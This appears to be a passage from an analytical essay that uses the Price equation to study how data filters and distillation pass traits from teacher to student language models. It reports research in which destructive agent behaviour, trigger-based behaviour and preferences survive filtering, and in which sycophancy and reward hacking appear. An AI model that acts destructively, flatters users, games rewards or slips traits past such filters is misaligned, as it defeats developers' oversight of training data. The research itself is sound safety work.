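The result is never negative, whatever the prompt is about, so in this simplified setting a filter that discards some prompts can slow the student's movement towards the teacher but can't reverse it. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

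The theorem doesn't literally cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, because the two have the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's data. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, but left the system prompt in place, nearly all the effect disappeared.

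In their reproduction, van der Weijden and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 filtered number sequences. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where one student named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of completions, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control sequences, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

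### Paraphrases and agents

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary sentences instead of number sequences, which are an unusual kind of training data. The teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love a certain animal, and it paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. Another language model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words associated with the animal. In a second version, the original sentences insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

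The table shows how many percentage points more often these students named the animal than students of a neutral teacher did:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. A student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the insults chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, close to the untrained model's 31.8%. However, the confidence intervals cover only variation between the 50 test questions, not variation from generating new data and retraining.

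Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect in agents. Their teacher tended to choose destructive actions, and they removed every run that named one. On ambiguous tasks, the students still chose a destructive action first an average of 35.5% of the time (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% for the three training seeds), compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. A control student whose teacher used reversible actions in the same format did so 6.9% of the time, so a small part of the increase probably comes from the format rather than the trait.

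Dang and colleagues then added a semantic filter, a language model that looked for any hint of destructive intent. It removed one run out of 1,200, and the average rate was 41.8%. The whole increase comes from the seed that lost one run, where the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, so it doesn't mean the extra filter made things worse. With this much variation, three seeds are enough to show that the semantic filter didn't eliminate the effect, but too few to measure a modest change in either direction.

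### Which term does the trait fall into?

In the output account, an output scores 1 if it expresses a preference for owls and 0 if it does not. Every kept list of numbers scores 0. If the teacher never mentioned owls, the filter had no variation to act on, so the selection term is zero. If 1% of the teacher's outputs mentioned owls and the filter removed them, the selection term is −0.01. In either case, selection by the filter can't produce a positive score, so the student's preference must be counted in the transmission term.

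The model account has only one teacher, so the selection term is again zero. The sign of the transmission term depends on which model is treated as the ancestor. If the ancestor is the teacher, and the teacher names owls 90% of the time (an invented figure) and the student 60%, the term is −0.30. If the ancestor is the original model, with its rate taken as 12%, the term is +0.48.

The negative number can be confusing because, in papers on subliminal learning, a teacher transmits a trait when the student acquires it. In the Price equation, the transmission term would be zero if the student inherited the teacher's preference in full.

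The probability-ratio account compares the original model's answers to the animal questions with the student's. "Owl" goes from 12% of answers to 60%, which gives it a fitness of 5, and the other answers have an average fitness of 0.40/0.88 = 0.45. The selection term is +0.48 and the transmission term is zero. This is selection among answers to the test questions, and the filter evaluated none of those answers.

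| | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|
| Output account, from kept lists to animal answers | 0 | +0.60 |
| Model account, from a teacher at 0.90 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Model account, from the original model | 0 | +0.48 |
| Probability-ratio account | +0.48 | 0 |

The probability-ratio account gives the opposite classification if the trait is the steering vector instead of the answer. Blank and colleagues measured the vector in the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything, so the trait score is the same for every possible output to that prompt. The probability ratios average 1 for each prompt, so they can't covary with this score. The selection term is therefore zero, and the change in the student's activations is all transmission. The account thus counts the student's preference for owls as selection, but counts the internal change that seems to cause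 it as transmission.

### Training prompts and test prompts

The +0.60 in the output account's row is misleading. The neutral teacher's student also trained on lists that score 0, and it chose owls 12% of the time. The same calculation would give that student a transmission term of +0.12, although it had learned nothing about owls.

This problem didn't arise in the running example because the teacher and student answered the same prompts. Here the filter acts on number sequences, but the researchers measure the trait on questions about animals. Let K be the average score of the kept outputs, and let S(train) and S(test) be the student's scores on the two sets of prompts. The apparent learning shift has two parts:

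S(test) − K = [S(train) − K] + [S(test) − S(train)]

The part in the first brackets is the learning shift on the training prompts, which is presumably zero because a student asked to continue a number sequence will write numbers. The other part compares one model's behavior on two kinds of prompt and accounts for the entire +0.60. Subtracting the control student's 0.12 isolates the effect of the teacher's trait, but it also introduces a student from outside the original population.

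Soubki and colleagues avoid the mismatch because both of their populations answer the same evaluation prompts. But that leaves out the filter's decisions, which apply to outputs to other prompts. Identifying the filter's contribution in the output account requires a rule that connects the two populations.

One possible rule is to score each training output by its effect on the student instead of by what it says. Let h be an output's *influence*, meaning how much training on it would raise the student's score on the test prompts. If influences add up, the effect of a training set of a given size is proportional to the average influence of the outputs in it. The derivation used earlier for the output account then gives

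average influence of kept outputs = E(h) + Cov(a, h)/E(a)

E(h) is the average influence of everything the teacher wrote, and the covariance term is the filter's contribution. If a filter checks only the format of the number lists, and well-formatted lists have the same average influence as the others, the covariance is zero. The increase then comes entirely from the teacher's writing. The rule is only approximate, because the influence of one output can depend on the others.

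*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note from November, suggests that the covariance can matter even without a teacher. Long and Paulo trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers, estimated how learning each number would affect the model's choice of favorite animal, and then trained a new student with some of the numbers masked. By choosing which numbers to mask, they could change the student's reported favorite. If the population is single numbers and the trait is each number's influence on that choice, the masking is selection. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between random seeds for the same training recipe. Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works.

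Dang and colleagues raise a related possibility for agents, that the student's trait depends on which prompts survive the filter. This would be selection between prompts, and an auditor who checked runs one at a time would miss it. For the three seeds, their keyword filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the teacher's runs, leaving data for 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts. The evidence that this affected the trait is weak. Stricter filtering was associated with a stronger trait in the student in eight of ten conditions, but this could be chance (p = 0.109). It could also arise because a teacher with a stronger trait would lose more runs to the filter. And in larger models, where the filter kept most of the data, the trait still transferred.

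### How far does the effect extend?

Subliminal learning is much stronger between copies of one model, but Tang and colleagues found traces of it between different ones. They used small models from the Pythia family and trained many teacher–student pairs on number sequences with varied settings. They then counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control:

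| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The largest increase in the last row was 61.1 points, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also made the student worse at modeling language. Blank and colleagues suggest that transfer between different models is weak because the models represent the same concept differently.

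The effect can also nearly disappear when the test prompt changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher. With the same system prompt in training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. With an empty system prompt in testing, it mentioned them in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The size of the trait, and of whichever Price equation term contains it, therefore depends on a system prompt that doesn't mention animals.

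LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended on the size of this addition and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the seed used for training. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, the five students for each trait shared one dataset, so the spread between those students probably understates the uncertainty.

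Most of the evidence concerns simple preferences, and even these don't transfer consistently. When Egan and colleagues had teachers summarize news stories, a preference for whales reached nearly 100% in the student, while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. Blank and colleagues could partly predict such differences, because preferences for animals whose steering vectors had no effect on the original model also didn't transfer. More complicated traits may be harder to pass on. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to act destructively only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of that behavior, although the teacher had also learned it less strongly.

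The amount of data needed also varies. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. But the agent students trained on an average of only 145 runs each.

Imperfect filters could explain some of the transfer. A second judge rejected about 2% of the accepted paraphrases of unrelated sentences. For the insulting sentences, Gisler and colleagues found seven accepted dolphin paraphrases that softened or reversed the insult, or 0.3% of those they checked. That seems too few to produce an 18-point increase, but in the agent study a single training example coincided with a large change.

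A filter can also miss a signal that is visible only across the whole dataset. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then generated artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Training on these lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. The frequencies therefore carried information about the teacher's favorite animal, even though no single list revealed it. If the trait were defined as the frequency of those numbers instead of a preference for an animal, it would be visible in the kept outputs, and a student that copied the frequencies exactly would have no learning shift.

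## Can an experiment show which term deserves the credit?

The student's preference for owls is transmission in the output account and selection in the probability-ratio account, and the arithmetic is correct in both. One response is that the choice between them is only bookkeeping. The Price equation is an identity, so its two sides are equal whatever caused the change. According to *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, the split into selection and transmission even holds however measurements are divided into sources and outcomes, and however those are linked. On this view, a developer may count either outputs or models, as long as they do so consistently, and no experiment could prove either account wrong.

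That seems right about the accounts. But a developer may also want to know how much less deferential the student would have been without the filter, and an experiment can answer that causal question.

### Is the equation empty?

The economist Matthijs van Veelen argues in *The problem with the price equation* (2020) that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless, except under restrictive assumptions about how fitness depends on the trait. According to Gardner, van Veelen and colleagues have compared the equation to an old footballers' joke that they will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other team.

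*The generalized Price equation* develops the criticism. Frank's "force" is the slope of a straight line that predicts fitness from the trait, but a straight line is only one possible model of fitness. Fitting a curve instead gives different coefficients and a different equation, which is also an identity. Van Veelen concludes that we should choose among these equations as statisticians choose among models, by asking which one could have generated the data.

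For a trait scored 0 or 1, like deference, fitting a curve instead of a line makes no difference, but adding a second variable can. The two judges from the earlier example both had a selection term of +0.10, but one checked only correctness while the other also passed half of the incorrect deferential answers. If we predict acceptance from deference alone, the slope is 0.25 for both judges. If we add correctness as a predictor, the slope for deference falls to 0 for the first judge and stays at 0.25 for the second.

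Van Veelen also objects that the "covariance" only summarizes the observed data. In one of his examples, a parent with a gene has two offspring and a parent without it has none. The regression slope of offspring number on the gene is exactly 2, but we can learn almost nothing about the gene's effect from two individuals. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, he complains that writers on the Price equation borrow terms from statistics without the usual concern for model choice and statistical significance.

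In the running example, the selection term is exactly +0.10 for the batch of 100 outputs. As an estimate of the filter's average effect on such batches, it has a 95% interval of roughly +0.03 to +0.17. With 10,000 outputs in the same proportions, the interval would be about +0.09 to +0.11.

Gardner replies that the footballers' answer is useful to a child who doesn't yet know the rules. He sees the Price equation mainly as a general definition of selection, which models with narrower assumptions can't supply, and thinks predictions should come from those models. Nettle also accepts that the right side of the equation contains no new information, but argues that we must write it out to see whether selection or something else produced a change.

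An example from Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, supports separating the two terms. A shopper picks the best of three apples, whose quality scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but bruises every apple while choosing, which lowers each score by 0.05. The average rises by 0.35, from 0.50 in the shop to 0.85 in the basket. The equation splits this rise into +0.40 from selection and −0.05 from everything else, so the effect of the bruising is visible in the second term but not in the total.

 

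These replies seem to answer the charge of emptiness, but a selection term of +0.10 doesn't imply that the student would have scored 0.10 lower without the filter.

### What a causal reading requires

Okasha and Otsuka compare the Price equation to sorting the cash in a purse into coins and notes. Asking how much of a change is due to selection is more like asking where the money came from. To answer that, we have to work out what the purse would contain without one of the sources. This requires a causal model, which specifies what affects what and which relationships would stay the same if we changed one part.

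Their default model assumes, as mentioned earlier with meiotic drive, that changing a parent's fitness would leave its transmission bias unchanged. They also describe a case where the terms no longer correspond to separate mechanisms. In that case, a gene raises fertility but also leads its carriers into a high-radiation region, which affects both their survival and mutation rate.

For training on filtered outputs, the main causal chain is

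teacher's outputs → filter's verdicts → kept data → student → student's deference

The outputs also affect the kept data directly, since they supply the text. The learner (the starting weights and the training procedure) affects the student. The learning shift depends on both the learner and the data, so changing the filter may change the shift even if the learner stays the same.

### The random-filter experiment

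A developer can measure the filter's causal effect by replacing its verdicts with a lottery:

1. Sample outputs from the teacher and save all of them, including those the filter later rejects.
2. Score every output for the trait before filtering, using a grader that is separate from the filter.
3. Run the filter and make one training set from the outputs it keeps.
4. Make a second training set by lottery. For each prompt, draw as many outputs as the filter kept, choosing at random from all the teacher's answers to that prompt.
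5. Train several students on each kind of data, with the same starting weights and settings but different random seeds. Hold a new lottery for each random-filter student.
6. Test all the students on the same prompts with the same grader.

Matching the prompts in step 4 separates the effect of which answers the filter keeps from the effect of how it changes the mix of prompts. Chaudhry's filter kept mostly answers to easier problems, so students given an unmatched lottery would have trained on much harder problems. To measure the effect of the prompt mix as well, a developer could train a third group on an unmatched lottery and compare it with the matched group.

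Suppose a developer runs the experiment on 100,000 outputs in the running example's proportions, enough to make chance differences between lotteries negligible. The invented results are:

| | Random filter | Real filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait score of kept outputs | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Learning shift | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Student's trait score | 0.43 | 0.56 | +0.13 |

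The filter caused 0.13 of the 0.16-point rise in deference. The remaining 0.03 would have happened anyway, because training on a random selection of the teacher's outputs also made the student slightly more deferential. The causal effect is larger than the selection term because the learning shift itself depends on what the filter kept:

causal effect = selection term + (learning shift with the real filter − learning shift with the random filter)

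The filter's causal effect equals the selection term only if the learning shift is the same in both groups. For example, a student trained too briefly to change would score 0.40 in either group, so the filter's causal effect would be zero even though the selection term is +0.10.

The extra 0.03 comes from the filter and the learner together. If the student had copied its data exactly, it would have scored 0.50 instead of 0.56, so the learning shift added 0.06. Adding the filter's 0.13 gives 0.19, which counts the shared 0.03 twice, like the overlap between selection and meiotic drive.

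However, the random-filter student's score of 0.43 implies that the learner responded to the makeup of the whole training set, perhaps by exaggerating a pattern as it became more common. The mechanism therefore can't be the same as in drive, where each carrier has a fixed transmission bias. A deferential output already scores 1, so its descendants can't score higher on average, and the descendants of other outputs can't score below 0. If the shift were fixed at 0 for deferential outputs and +0.12 for the others, which gives the observed +0.06 for the filtered data, the random-filter student would score 0.472 and the filter's effect would be only 0.088. Any other fixed shifts that fit the filtered data would make the effect smaller still.

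### What would the rejected outputs have taught?

A rejected output has no descendants, so it has no observed transmission bias. Okasha and Otsuka point out that the estimated effect of selection depends on the value we fill in for such members. In the example, the possibilities are:

| Assumed shift for rejected outputs | Estimated difference made by the filter |
|---|---|
| Zero, which was Price's convention | +0.124 |
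| The same average shift as the kept outputs | +0.10 |
| The shift implied by the random-filter student | +0.13 |

For causal analysis, they prefer the value an individual would have had if it had left offspring, which biologists can't observe. A developer can approximate it by training a student on data that include a fair share of the outputs the filter would have rejected.

The experiment can also support a cautious forecast. Breeders predict the response to selection by multiplying the selected parents' advantage by heritability, which measures how strongly offspring resemble their parents. Here the filter raised the average of the kept data by 0.10 and the student's score by 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. If that ratio held, requiring two reviewers, with a selection term of +0.20, would produce a student at 0.69. But the ratio can't hold for every filter, because a student trained only on deferential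 outputs would then score 1.21, which is impossible. The developer would need to train another student to test the forecast.

### How many students are enough?

If students trained on the same kind of data vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of the difference between two groups of three students is about 0.016. The effect of 0.13 would be clear, but the 0.03 by which it exceeds the selection term could be noise. Eight students per group would reduce the standard error to 0.01.

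Chaudhry's study is a useful precedent. Chaudhry used three seeds per condition and registered the main comparisons and the criterion for success before training. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the pooled standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign on a harder test. Evaluating the same trained model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points, so testing both groups on the same hardware would also be sensible.

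### Experiments that come close

Several published experiments compare filtered data with unfiltered or randomly chosen data, mostly to measure skills. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 examples with rejection sampling or 1,181 without it. The average benchmark score was 0.421 with filtering and 0.205 without. Training on the unfiltered data made the model worse than the original, so comparing the model trained on filtered data with the original would understate the filter's effect.

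The same comparison would overstate the filter's effect in *3DCodeFactory* (2026), which trained agents to write code for 3D scenes. The original 27-billion-parameter model scored 53.0 on one benchmark. Training on randomly sampled, unfiltered runs raised this to 63.9, and training on filtered runs raised it to 70.1. The filter therefore accounts for about 6 of the 17 points gained.

The filter's effect also varied with the model being trained. Filtering raised the average score across three benchmarks by 7.1 points for a 9-billion-parameter model but only 3.1 points for the larger one. If both models trained on the same data, the selection term was the same for both, even though the filter's causal effect differed.

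*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two real filters with a random one at several training-set sizes. Student models trained with either real filter generally did better, but results fluctuated at intermediate sizes. The paper suggests this may reflect lucky random draws, which is a good reason to repeat the random filtering.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) report the evidence closest to the running example. They fine-tuned models to misbehave in particular ways, then trained them further with methods meant to make their behavior more consistent. One method generated three answers and kept the one the model was most confident in. This further training reduced sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased it. It generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

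In Africa and Mani's experiments, training models on their own outputs without selection accounted for much of the reduction in unstable failures such as reward hacking. Selection and self-revision contributed to the increase in sycophancy. The share of a change caused by selection can therefore differ between traits, even with similar training methods.

They also propose an easier check: seeing whether outputs with higher filter scores misbehave more often. If scores and misbehavior are unrelated, choosing the highest-scoring outputs should have little effect, so a large change in the student would suggest another cause. In the output account, this tests whether the selection term is zero. The check could miss a subliminal effect, where the kept outputs look no different but influence the student more. The random-filter experiment could detect this effect because it measures the students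 themselves.

### Does the filter respond to deference itself?

Even a clear result from the random-filter experiment wouldn't show that the filter favors deference itself. Okasha and Otsuka use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait, which requires only that the trait be associated with fitness, and selection *for* a trait, which requires that the trait cause differences in fitness.

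Soubki and colleagues simulated selection of a trait without selection for it. Every possible answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. They also gave each answer a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

One can detect selection for a trait by changing only that trait. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds and glued the feathers to others. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success.

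A developer can do something similar by rewriting incorrect, non-deferential answers so that they defer to the user but keep the same error. Of the two judges discussed above, the one who checks only correctness would still reject all the rewritten answers, while the other would pass half. If the developer is using the second judge, correcting that judge would address the problem. With the first, the developer would do better to add questions on which the user is wrong.

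### Which account to use

The output account is best for auditing a filter, the model account for comparing teachers or finished students, and the probability-ratio account for tracking a trait through training. Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring unwanted traits throughout training, not just at the end, and suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward if one increases.

Auditing a filter requires some record of what it rejected, because the kept outputs alone don't show whether it raised or lowered the average score. In the running example, the 60 kept outputs have an average score of 0.50. If all 40 rejected outputs were deferential, the teacher's average was 0.70 and the selection term was −0.20. If none were, the teacher's average was 0.30 and the selection term was +0.20.

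Saving the average score of all the outputs would let the developer calculate the selection term, but only for traits that had been measured. The developer needs the rejected texts to study a new trait, test a different filter or hold the lottery. If those texts weren't saved, the developer can sample from the teacher again with the same model, prompts and settings, but may no longer have access to them if another company supplied the teacher.

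If storage is limited, the developer can save a random sample of the rejected outputs. One matched lottery needs, on average, a share of each prompt's rejects equal to that prompt's pass rate. That share is 60% in the running example, but would be about 9% for a typical prompt with a filter as strict as the one Golubev and colleagues used for software repairs.
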